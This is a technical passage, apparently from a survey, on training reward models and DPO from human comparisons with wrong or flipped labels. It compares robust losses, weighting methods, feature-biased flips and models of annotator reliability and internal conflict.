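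When people's errors follow a logistic model, a learner that doesn't choose which pairs to ask about is inefficient if it receives only near-ties. If people are right 51% of the time, it takes about 3,500 answers to get one bit of information, and that number grows without limit as their accuracy approaches 50%. Ge and colleagues show that the number of answers needed can then grow exponentially as the required accuracy of the learner's predictions increases. This is a worst case, and the number stays manageable if the pairs are well spread out.

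Errors can also help a passive learner. Suppose one option in every pair is better on all features. An error-free person with positive weights always picks it, so even unlimited answers reveal nothing more about the weights. If the person makes logistic errors, the error rate for each pair reveals the gap in reward between its options, and the learner can work out the weights from enough different gaps. Ge and colleagues attribute this advantage to the strong assumption about the noise. The learner relies on the exact shape of the logistic curve, so if the curve is wrong, the weights will be wrong too.

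With active learning and error-free answers, a version of bisection recovers m weights to within ε using on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions. If answers can be wrong, the learner asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, the two options must be nearly tied, so the learner has located the boundary in that direction and moves on to the next direction. The number of repetitions grows with 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the person's accuracy at the smallest gap between options that still matters. The method requires independent errors and the ability to construct options with any desired features.

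### A third of the labels reversed

These results concern estimates of the reward, but developers of language models care about the quality of the responses that a reward model helps to select. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a study from September 2026, measure how this quality grows with the number of comparisons M. In their theory, true rewards follow a normal distribution, and the best achievable gain grows roughly as

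√min(log M, K)

where K limits how far selection may move the model from its original behaviour. The same upper bound holds for error-free and logistic answers. Errors reduce the gain that the theory can guarantee for a given M, but that loss vanishes as M grows.

The experiments treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt. They ran the two smaller sizes both with error-free labels and with labels drawn from the logistic model, 33.6% of which differed from the error-free ones.

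The gain followed the square root of log M closely in both cases. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with error-free labels and 95.1% with noisy ones, though log M fitted the noisy results about equally well. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy data need more comparisons before the errors average out and the predicted pattern becomes clear. The fits describe the shape of the growth, so they don't show how many extra labels are needed to make up for the noise.

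The flip rate alone doesn't determine how much information a label gives. If each label had the same 33.6% chance of being false, a question that splits the learner's belief evenly would give 0.08 bits. If instead 67.2% of the pairs were exact ties and the rest were error-free, the flip rate would be the same but the average would be 0.33 bits, provided the learner could tell which pairs were ties. Logistic errors lie between these extremes, so in the best case the learner needs between 3 and 13 times as many labels as it would without errors.

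Even at the higher estimate, noise would reduce the final gain only modestly if the square-root pattern holds. Suppose noise had the same effect as discarding 12 of every 13 labels, making 300,000 noisy labels as informative as about 23,000 clean ones. The square root of log M would fall by only 11%. When a person answers just twenty questions for a robot, there are no labels to spare, so the choice of questions matters far more.

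## Training neural reward models on labels that may be reversed

A logistic likelihood never rules out a reward function completely, but a neural network trained with it can still learn an incorrect reward function from reversed labels. This can happen because the penalty for contradicting a label has no upper limit, and a large network has enough parameters to fit reversed labels individually. Researchers have proposed many changes to the training loss, but most require a guess at the fraction of labels that are reversed, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from labels that researchers reversed themselves.

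### Why the logistic loss is fragile

Reward models for language models normally use β = 1, so when the network contradicts a label by a wide reward gap, the loss is about equal to that gap. Contradicting one label by 20 adds as much loss as agreeing with about 400 labels by 3 each.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) trained an ordinary logistic reward model and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. The model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, scoring the worse response higher by 3.8 on average and by about 20 in the worst cases.

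A linear reward with ten weights can't change its verdict on one pair without changing many others, so the true labels hold it in place. A network can raise its score for one text and leave most other scores alone. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, split the expected loss for an item whose label is false with probability ρ:

expected loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on the true label + ρ × loss on the false label

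Ordinary training reduces the total loss over all comparisons, so a network that brings this loss close to zero has learned the false labels as well as the true ones. In another experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter model was trained for five passes over the same graded comparisons. It predicted the exact grade of 60% of the training comparisons but only 30% of new ones, so it had probably memorised many individual labels.

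Stopping training early limits this. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses training that stops after a finite number of steps, because that is closer to how developers train language models than the usual assumption of convergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) held back part of the data for validation and adjusted the regularisation so that the validation loss was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

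False labels cause the same trouble in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the reward of a response to be a constant times

ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

and minimises the logistic loss on the gap between the two responses. As *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out, a reversed label then pushes the language model itself in the wrong direction.

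### A floor under the error probability

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, on the grounds that people make some errors however large the gap is. If σ is the logistic probability of the recorded answer, the model's probability becomes

0.9σ + 0.05

If 10% of answers are assumed to be random, the probability of a label is 0.05 + 0.9σ, where σ is the probability the reward model would otherwise assign to it. This probability never falls below 0.05, so the loss from one label never exceeds −ln 0.05, or about 3. Half of all random answers are correct by luck, so the assumption is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. For a general flip rate ε, the probability is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ.

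The floor also reduces the gradient from labels that the network contradicts. A label contradicted by a gap of 1 keeps 83% of the gradient it would have without the floor. At a gap of 5 it keeps 11%, and at a gap of 10 less than 0.1%. In the two-route example, an absent-minded choice of the fast route at t = 0.1 moved the peak of the logistic posterior from 0.71 to 0.50. With this floor and β = 10, the peak is at 0.70 despite this choice.

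The protection also limits the influence of correct labels that contradict the network's confident mistakes. These labels affect training as little as false ones do, so the network may never correct those mistakes.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its opposite. If L(gap) is the logistic loss when the gap favours the recorded answer, the smoothed loss is

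(1 − ε) L(gap) + ε L(−gap)

The smoothed loss is lowest where σ = 1 − ε, at a reward gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1 this gap is 2.2, and the loss rises beyond it. Smoothing therefore stops the network from becoming ever more confident about labels it already agrees with. It does little about labels the network contradicts, where the loss still grows without limit, at 90% of the usual rate.

Smoothing also shrinks reward gaps that the flips have already shrunk. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but 10% of the labels on many such pairs are reversed. Plain logistic training gives a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, although the true preference is certain. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the target probability from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which reduces the gap to 1.5.

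### Subtracting the effect of flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term and rescale:

((1 − ε) L(gap) − ε L(−gap)) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the plain loss on the true label. Suppose the network scores the truly better response 5 higher than the other, and ε = 0.1. The corrected loss is −0.618 if the label is true, which has probability 0.9, and 5.632 if it is false. The average is 0.007, the same as the plain loss on the true label.

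Since L(−gap) equals L(gap) plus the gap, the formula simplifies to

L(gap) − (ε / (1 − 2ε)) × gap

The correction thus adds a constant pull towards every recorded answer, true or false. This works because more labels are true than false. However, the loss has no lower limit. At ε = 0.1 it keeps falling by 0.125 for every unit the gap widens, so a network that can memorise labels can lower it indefinitely. Chowdhury and colleagues' proofs avoid this by assuming the gaps are bounded.

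The table compares the penalties for a single label.

| Loss | Contradicted by 10 | Contradicted by 5 | Agreed with by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.007 |
| Error floor, 10% random answers | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.058 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.51 |
| Unbiased correction, ε = 0.1 | 11.3 | 5.6 | −0.62 |

The corrected loss is right on average but varies more from label to label. For linear rewards, Chowdhury and colleagues show that reaching a given accuracy at a flip rate of ε takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean data. The factor is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

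They tested the correction by training GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and they reversed 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. Plain DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, smoothing 0.83 and the correction 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model and then optimised against it, the plain version scored 0.78, smoothing 0.87 and the correction 0.94. The test suits the method because they removed all pairs with nearly equal rewards and chose at random which of the remaining labels to reverse.

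### Guessing the flip rate

The floor, smoothing and the correction all need a value for ε, and published estimates differ even for the same dataset. For HH-RLHF, Pan and colleagues estimate that 39% of labels are wrong, while Wu estimates 10–15%. The 63% agreement between researchers and annotators would imply an error rate of about 24% if both groups had the same preferences and erred equally often. *ROPO* (2024) and *PORT* (2026) cite 20–40% for preference data in general.

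The 39% figure probably doesn't measure reversed comparisons. Pan and colleagues used software that flags labels when a trained model's predictions contradict them. They counted 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, so they seem to have labelled each response as good or bad on its own. With labels like these, the software can flag a poor response as mislabelled even if it was correctly preferred to a worse one.

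A wrong guess matters most for the unbiased correction. Suppose that in a large group of similar pairs, a share P of the labels favours A. With unlimited data, the floor and the correction both estimate the error-free probability of preferring A as

(P − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If P is 90%, assuming ε = 0.05 gives 94% and assuming 0.1 gives 100%. Assuming 0.2 gives 117%, which is impossible, so both losses keep widening the gap. Under the floor, the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. Under the correction, it stays constant, so the gap keeps growing until regularisation or the end of training stops it. Overestimating the error rate is therefore unsafe here, unlike in noisy bisection, where it was the safe choice.

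### Filtering and reweighting

These losses apply the same ε to every pair, whereas filtering and weighting methods are meant to identify individual wrong labels. Pan and colleagues compare each label with the network's scores for texts of similar meaning and leave the worst-matching labels out of the loss. The designer has to choose in advance what share of the data to keep, which again requires a rough estimate of the flip rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) instead weights pairs differently, using one extra parameter whose best value may depend on the task.

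A method that removes surprising labels also removes rare true ones. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pairs follow a common pattern and the other 50 are exceptions where people prefer the opposite. If 10% of the labels in each group are reversed and the network has learned only the common pattern, its predictions disagree with 95 false labels on the ordinary pairs and 45 true labels on the exceptions. A filter that drops all 140 leaves only five labels on the exceptions, all of them false, so the network has no evidence that the exceptions exist. Like a strict feasible set, the filter removes whatever conflicts with what was inferred earlier.

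Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, lower the weight of suspect labels gradually. They give each label a reliability w between 0 and 1 and model its probability as

wσ + (1 − w)(1 − σ)

With w = 1 the label counts fully, with w = ½ it carries no information, and with w = 0 it counts as its opposite. Setting w to 1 − ε for every label would give the error floor again. The training alternates between two updates:

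1. Fit the model with the current weights, starting with plain DPO. Divide each label's gap by a robust estimate of the standard deviation of all the gaps.
2. Keep w = 1 for every label that the model agrees with or contradicts by less than a set cut. Lower w for the others, and lower it further for stronger contradictions.

In the language-model experiments, the cutoff was 0.85 standard deviations. On the first pass, a label that conflicts with the model's prediction by one standard deviation gets w = 0.91, and one that conflicts by three gets w = 0.60. A label with w = 0.60 can shift the odds between two reward functions by a factor of at most 2.25 (0.6/0.4 for one and 0.4/0.6 for the other).

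Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can detect reversed labels. Suppose the true rewards are known, people follow the logistic model, and a label has a 50% chance of being reversed. The best possible guess about whether it was reversed is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|gap|)), where the gap is the difference between the two options' rewards. This error rate is 27% at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5, so reversed labels are hard to distinguish from honest ones when the options have similar rewards.

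### Simulated labels with known flips

The October 2026 study by Luo and colleagues compares most of these remedies on linear rewards. The researchers simulated answers with the logistic model, then reversed a random share of them. The table shows the error in the estimated weights divided by the length of the true weight vector, averaged over 12 settings with 100 runs each. With every label corrected, the error would be 0.162.

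| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic (DPO) | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
| Label smoothing | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 | 0.884 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 |
| Error floor | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| Dropping the least expected labels | 0.722 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.412 | 0.620 |
| Reliability weights | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

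Smoothing did worse than no remedy at every flip rate, as the double shrinkage predicts. When no labels were reversed, the correction, the floor and the filter did much worse than plain training because they still adjusted for reversals. The filter did worst. It removed honest but surprising answers, which made people look more consistent than they are and probably inflated the weights. The clearest advantage of reliability weights is that they lost little on clean labels. At flip rates of 10% and above, they stayed within 7% of the simple error floor.

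The researchers chose each method's constants, including the assumed flip rate, using a fifth of the comparisons that they had set aside with correct labels, which a developer would not have.

The corrections also improved the scale of the weights far more than their direction. Averaged over the four positive flip rates, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.383 radians for plain DPO and between 0.374 and 0.391 for every other method. A linear reward's rankings depend only on the direction of its weights, so the corrections would have changed very few rankings. This holds for flips that are independent of the features.

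The results differed when only easy comparisons, those with gaps of at least 3.5, could be reversed, a pattern that resembles human lapses. Reliability weights flagged 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the others, and reduced the angle from 0.150 to 0.092. Dropping the least expected labels reduced it almost as much, to 0.095.

### Flips in language-model training

Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI. Another reward model judged the responses. The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat those of a model trained with plain DPO on unflipped labels. A rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

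| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, true flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Unbiased correction, true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| *PLC-DPO* | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

*PLC-DPO* estimates how likely each label is to be correct, reversed or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. Both this method and the reliability weights did as well with 30% of labels reversed as with none.

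*PLC-DPO* and reliability weights may help mainly by reducing the influence of labels that the model finds hard to fit, whether or not those labels are wrong. Both methods beat plain DPO even when no labels had been reversed. Finding reversed labels can't be the main reason they help, because *PLC-DPO* spread its corrections evenly across reversed and unreversed pairs and still did as well as reliability weights. Reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the others. Resistance to flips also depended on training length. After one pass through the data instead of two, the win rate with reliability weights fell from 46% at a flip rate of 10% to 32% at 30%.

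### Accuracy and margin come apart

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons for which it scores the preferred response higher. Wu's label-swapping experiment shows that accuracy reveals little about false labels. Wu trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after reversing up to half of the labels.

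DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It reached chance level only at 50%. The average reward gap in favour of the preferred response, which Wu calls the reward margin, shrank much faster. On a fitted curve, the margin halved with 16% of labels reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

Most of this follows from the logistic model. Random flips move every choice probability towards one half but not past it, so the reward gaps shrink while the ranking stays the same. A small gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, so it halves when 25% of labels are flipped. Larger gaps halve at lower flip rates. DeBERTa fits this pattern, but Gemma's margin shrank more slowly than the logistic model predicts. A smaller margin partly reflects the fact that the labels are less predictable, so halving it doesn't make the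 reward model half as useful.

At a flip rate of 10%, DeBERTa's accuracy had barely changed, but it ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unswapped labels. At 30%, it ranked 20% differently. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. Each model trained on swapped labels still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of responses grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

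### Graded labels

HelpSteer2 records how much better one response is than the other on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. Afsharrad and colleagues learn thresholds between neighbouring levels. The probability of each level is the probability that a logistic variable centred on the reward gap falls between its two thresholds. Their method made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for the ordinary logistic model, and the average size of an error fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in error size is hard to interpret because the method also penalises large thresholds, which can shrink the whole reward scale. The likelihood sets no minimum probability for a label, and the penalty for a badly contradicted label still grows in proportion to the reward gap.

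A robustness test on Llama-3.1-8B replaced some of the labels with random levels. The average RewardBench score was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. A random level has the wrong sign three times in seven and is zero once in seven, so 50% random labels means that about 21% of the preferences were reversed and another 7% became ties. When labels were instead moved up or down by one level, the score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even with every label moved.

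The test did not include an ordinary logistic model trained on the same damaged labels, so it doesn't show that grades make training more robust. Some of the differences also look like chance, since the score for reasoning tasks was higher with 75% random labels (0.724) than with 50% (0.619).

### Errors that people made themselves

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reversing a random share of labels as the standard test of robustness. The test is popular because researchers know which labels are wrong. In human data, nobody knows which labels are wrong, and the errors are concentrated on pairs of similar quality.

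Wu tried to imitate mistakes on close pairs by reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. The reward signal nearly disappeared, and DeBERTa's ranking changed for 40% of the test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed it for only 23%. However, someone who can't tell two responses apart picks the worse one about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every close pair. That teaches the model a consistent wrong rule, so the test probably exaggerates the harm from honest mistakes. Corrections designed for random flips can also backfire when flips follow a pattern, and *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a case where they depended on response length.

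Chowdhury and colleagues came closest to a test on human errors when they trained on HH-RLHF with an assumed flip rate of 10%. They measured how much DPO improved a model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. For Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 46% with plain DPO, 39% with smoothing and 51% with the unbiased correction. For GPT-2-large, it was 22%, 18% and 24%. The correction helped both models, but this doesn't show that it undid human errors. It also pushes the model harder towards every label, which alone could raise the win rate. A direct test would need pairs that the same people had judged several times. Researchers could then train on one answer per pair and check the model against each person's usual answer.

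## When errors are not the random noise the model assumes

The fixed-accuracy and logistic models both assume that errors are independent. The first also assumes that every comparison has the same error probability, and the second that this probability depends only on the reward gap between the two options. Real errors can systematically favour options with a particular feature, such as longer texts. Some answers that a model counts as errors also come from people with different preferences. In both cases, more answers can make the learner more confident in a wrong reward.

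### When errors change only the scale

The direction of the reward weights determines every ranking, while their length affects only how consistent the person's choices are in the model.

Luo and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Brillinger that covers a favourable case. Suppose the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and each label has the same chance of being wrong whatever the features are. With enough data, ordinary logistic regression still finds the true direction of the weights, and the random flips only shrink the estimates.

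The reason is symmetry. Suppose there are two features, rescaled so that the feature differences ψ form a round cloud. The labels depend only on w · ψ and on chance, so reflecting the cloud across the line through zero and the true weights w leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Any candidate weights and their mirror image therefore have the same logistic loss. Since the loss has only one minimum, that minimum must be its own mirror image and so lie on the line. If fewer than half the labels are false, it lies on the same side of zero as w.

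The argument does not depend on the shape of the error curve, so it also holds for people who lapse on easy questions or err at a constant rate, as long as the error probability depends only on the gap. If the cloud is round, a learner that assumes the wrong curve will misjudge the scale but not the direction.

### Errors that follow a feature

Suppose an annotator who wants only quality compares pairs of texts that differ by one unit of quality and one unit of length. The better text is longer in half of the pairs. The table shows how often the annotator picks the better text in two cases, each with an overall error rate of 25%, and the weights that logistic regression finds with unlimited data and β = 1.

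| | Random errors | Errors favour long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the better text is longer | 75% | 90% |
| Correct when the better text is shorter | 75% | 60% |
| Fitted weight on quality | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Fitted weight on length | 0 | 0.90 |

In the second case, the fitted direction is 35° away from the true one. The learned reward gives a higher score to a text that is one unit worse than another if it is also at least 1.5 units longer.

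Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimated weight on length from 0.28 to 0.03, but the estimate stays centred on 0.90. Someone who really valued length at 0.90 and quality at 1.30 would give the same answers with the same frequencies, so comparisons alone can't show whether the annotator is biased or likes long texts. A developer needs other evidence, or has to decide that length should not count.

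Biased errors can produce perfectly consistent labels. Luo and colleagues describe label flips on exactly the pairs that the true weights and some other weights rank differently. If the two weight vectors are 36° apart and the cloud of feature differences is round, this affects only 20% of the labels. If the person makes no other errors, every label then agrees with the wrong weights. A strict learner would find a non-empty feasible set, and a method that looks for labels inconsistent with its own model would find nothing to correct.

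Their simulations include a less extreme version, in which the features were skewed and the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the simulated preferences. Averaged over flip rates of 10–40%, plain logistic fitting missed the true direction by 34°, compared with 22° for random flips. With every label corrected, the error was 9° in both cases, so the skewed features did little harm by themselves. None of the robust methods reduced the 34° error below 32°. They reduced the total error in the weights from 0.67 to as little as 0.53 of the true vector's length, but mostly by correcting the scale.

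### Flips that favour short responses

*Learning Where It Matters* compares random and length-dependent label flips by training the language model Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. In one condition, the researchers flipped labels at random. In the other, they chose which pairs to flip by response length, so that the labels favoured shorter responses.

They tested plain DPO, their own method GAPO, and Dr. DPO, the weighting method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. GAPO reduces the influence of pairs whose reward gap is fragile:

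1. For each batch of comparisons, find the small change to the network's parameters that would reduce the average reward gap most.
2. Apply this change temporarily and measure how much each pair's gap falls.
3. Undo the change, then train on the batch, giving less weight to the pairs whose gap fell most.

The table shows how often each trained model gave the preferred response in held-out comparisons the higher reward.

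| Labels reversed | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

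Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered plain DPO's score by one percentage point, while reversing 10% based on response length lowered it by almost twelve. Dr. DPO beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips, but once 20% or more of the labels were reversed by length, it did worse than both plain DPO and guessing. A likely reason is that once the model has learned that shorter is better, correct labels that favour long responses look like errors.

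GAPO held up better, but at 40% it only matched plain DPO. Unlike plain DPO, GAPO also divides each response's log-probability by the response's length. The test had no baseline with that feature alone, so the division may account for some of GAPO's advantage on length-dependent flips. Plain DPO's accuracy was lower at 10% than at 20% or 30%, which suggests differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

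### Two travellers who look like one

Pooling answers from several people also makes disagreement look like error. Suppose 60% of people are certain that A is better and 40% are certain that B is. A logistic model fitted to all their answers gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher than B's, which describes a weak preference that nobody holds. If B then gains a small advantage worth 0.5 to everyone, the pooled ranking reverses, although nobody in the first group would change their mind.

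Such a fit can be very convincing. In the two-route example, suppose a robot questions the two travellers who would accept delays of three and seven minutes and never err, but doesn't know they are two people. It asks both of them many questions, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best-fitting logistic curve has w = 0.5 and β of about 8.7. This describes a single traveller who would accept five minutes and makes errors on close calls, much like the person with β = 10 in earlier calculations.

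With enough answers, the robot could detect the problem, because at t = 0.4 the fitted curve predicts that 70% of answers will be "quiet", while the true share is 50%. The problem is much harder to detect with texts, which have no such adjustable threshold.

### A reliability for each worker

If people differ only in how careful they are, a learner can estimate each person's reliability along with the rewards. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give every worker s a separate rationality coefficient:

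probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_s × gap))

A coefficient of 1 describes a reliable worker, 0 someone who clicks at random, and −1 someone who gives reversed answers. Each item has a single reward, which is the same for all workers.

The coefficients multiply the rewards, so the log-likelihood no longer has a single peak. The algorithm, BoRaEM, introduces an extra random variable for each comparison, which turns the logistic curve into a quadratic expression that is easy to maximise. It starts every worker at 0.8 and repeats these steps:

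1. For each comparison, multiply the worker's coefficient by the current reward gap to get η, and compute κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η).
2. For each worker, let d be the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. Set the worker's coefficient to the sum of d divided by twice the sum of κd².
3. Solve a system of linear equations for the rewards, then shift and rescale them to a standard range.

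The algorithm alternates steps 2 and 3 several times before it recomputes κ. Suppose a worker judges ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and picks the better item eight times. If the rewards stay fixed, the worker's coefficient goes from 0.8 to 1.26, then 1.36, and settles at 1.39, which is ln(0.8/0.2). This example leaves out a prior that pulls coefficients slightly towards zero. Each round raises the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best overall.

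The researchers tested the method on two datasets with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ranked correctly. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, gives each worker a flip rate instead of a rationality coefficient.

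| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Same coefficient for everyone | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Separate coefficients (BoRaEM) | 79.2% | 69.6% |
| Separate flip rates (Crowd-BT) | 79.2% | 70.0% |

The gains are small, partly because the creators of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed easy questions. Separate coefficients matter more when many workers are unreliable. Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who answered at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or gave reversed answers. When these workers made up as much as 44% of the workforce, BoRaEM's ranking of the faces remained close to the true one, while the ranking from a shared coefficient became much worse. In simulations with few comparisons and no malicious workers, the shared coefficient did better because there was too little data to estimate each worker's reliability.

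The method can tell random clicking from reversed answers, but it can't tell a careless worker from a dissenting one. Because it assumes everyone shares the same rewards, it can represent dissent only as low or negative reliability. Someone who agrees with the majority on half of the questions and firmly disagrees on the other half gets a coefficient near zero, as does someone who answers without reading the questions. This does little harm when workers judge which face is older, but when they judge which answer is better, the method treats a minority's values as noise.

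If the same two groups disagree on every question, splitting the population 60 to 40, the algorithm gives the larger group positive coefficients and the smaller group negative ones. It then reverses the minority's answers and counts them as further evidence for the majority's ranking. Repeating questions would distinguish dissent from carelessness, since dissenters give the same answer each time and careless workers often don't. A learner could also fit a separate reward to each person or group, but this would require many more comparisons.

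### Conflict within one person

A single person can also want incompatible things. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who judge by several priorities and can't always trade one off against another. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. In another, it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A person may be unable to choose in the first case because both losses matter a great deal, and in the second because neither does.

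The logistic model keeps only the reward gap. Flanigan and Si keep the weighted evidence for each side separate. Let s⁺ be the total for A and s⁻ the total for B, so that the gap is s⁺ − s⁻. The person is indifferent if

s⁺ + s⁻ < τ₁

and conflicted if the evidence exceeds that threshold but

|s⁺ − s⁻| < τ₂ (s⁺ + s⁻)

Suppose someone gives speed a weight of 1/3 and clearance a weight of 2/3. If drive A is 1 unit faster than drive B but leaves 0.5 units less clearance, the evidence for each drive is 0.33. If the differences are only 0.01 and 0.005, the evidence for each is 0.0033. The logistic model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either drive in both cases. With both thresholds at 0.25, the person is conflicted about the first pair and indifferent about the second.

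People do show signs of conflict. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation, each with three comparisons. They found at least one sign of conflict, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the interviews. One participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

A learner can let people say that they can't decide. In simulations with both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these answers brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions, and to 0.014 after 100. With forced choices that followed the logistic model exactly, the error after 100 questions was 0.16. A learner that discarded the undecided answers did worse, with an error of 0.34. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent added almost nothing to a plain "can't decide".

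"Can't decide" answers are informative because they bound the weights on both sides. In the two-route example, suppose the traveller can't decide whenever the detour is within half a minute of their limit. If they say so at t = 0.7, w must be between 0.65 and 0.75. Error-free bisection would need three or four answers to reach a range that narrow.

However, the simulated people reported indifference exactly when the total evidence was below the threshold, without random error, so every decisive answer also gave the learner a hard constraint. Part of the gain may come from this assumption, and a real person's mistaken answer could rule out the true weights. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people might also overuse the indifference option to avoid thinking.

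Some priorities can't be expressed in single comparisons. Suppose someone wants two goods shared almost equally between two people, a and b, with a very slight preference for a. If they are asked about each good separately, without knowing who will get the other, they choose a both times. A learner that treats the questions separately concludes that a should get both goods, which is close to the worst outcome by this person's own standard. Repeating the questions wouldn't correct this, because the person didn't answer carelessly and would give the same answers again.

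### Assuming the wrong rationality coefficient

A wrong rationality coefficient β does little harm if the weights w can grow or shrink to compensate, since only the product of β and w matters. A learner that limits w to length 1 can compensate for a β that is too large by shortening w, but it can't fully compensate for one that is too small. In the two-route example, the coefficient on the delay fixes the scale, so a wrong β changes the estimate. The table shows this for the five original answers, with a true weight of 0.7 and a uniform prior.

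| Assumed β | Most probable w | How much more probable it is than 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.01 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 0.55 | 15 times |

Underestimating the person's consistency leaves the learner too uncertain. At β = 3, for example, even w = 1 remains more than half as probable as the best estimate. Overestimating consistency makes the learner confident in a wrong answer. The fixed-accuracy model is much less sensitive to a wrong setting because it uses only the sign of the gap. Giving careful and careless people the same coefficient also misjudges their consistency, but the results of Shejole and colleagues suggest that this does little harm unless many workers are unreliable.

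### When a wrong model still ranks well

Flanigan and Si also tested what happens when the learner's model of the person has the wrong form. They simulated 40 people, each with weights on five features, who had to choose which of two candidates should get a scarce resource. The people followed the logistic model when they had a clear preference, but used some other rule when they were conflicted or indifferent. The learner assumed the logistic model throughout and kept collecting choices until its estimates settled.

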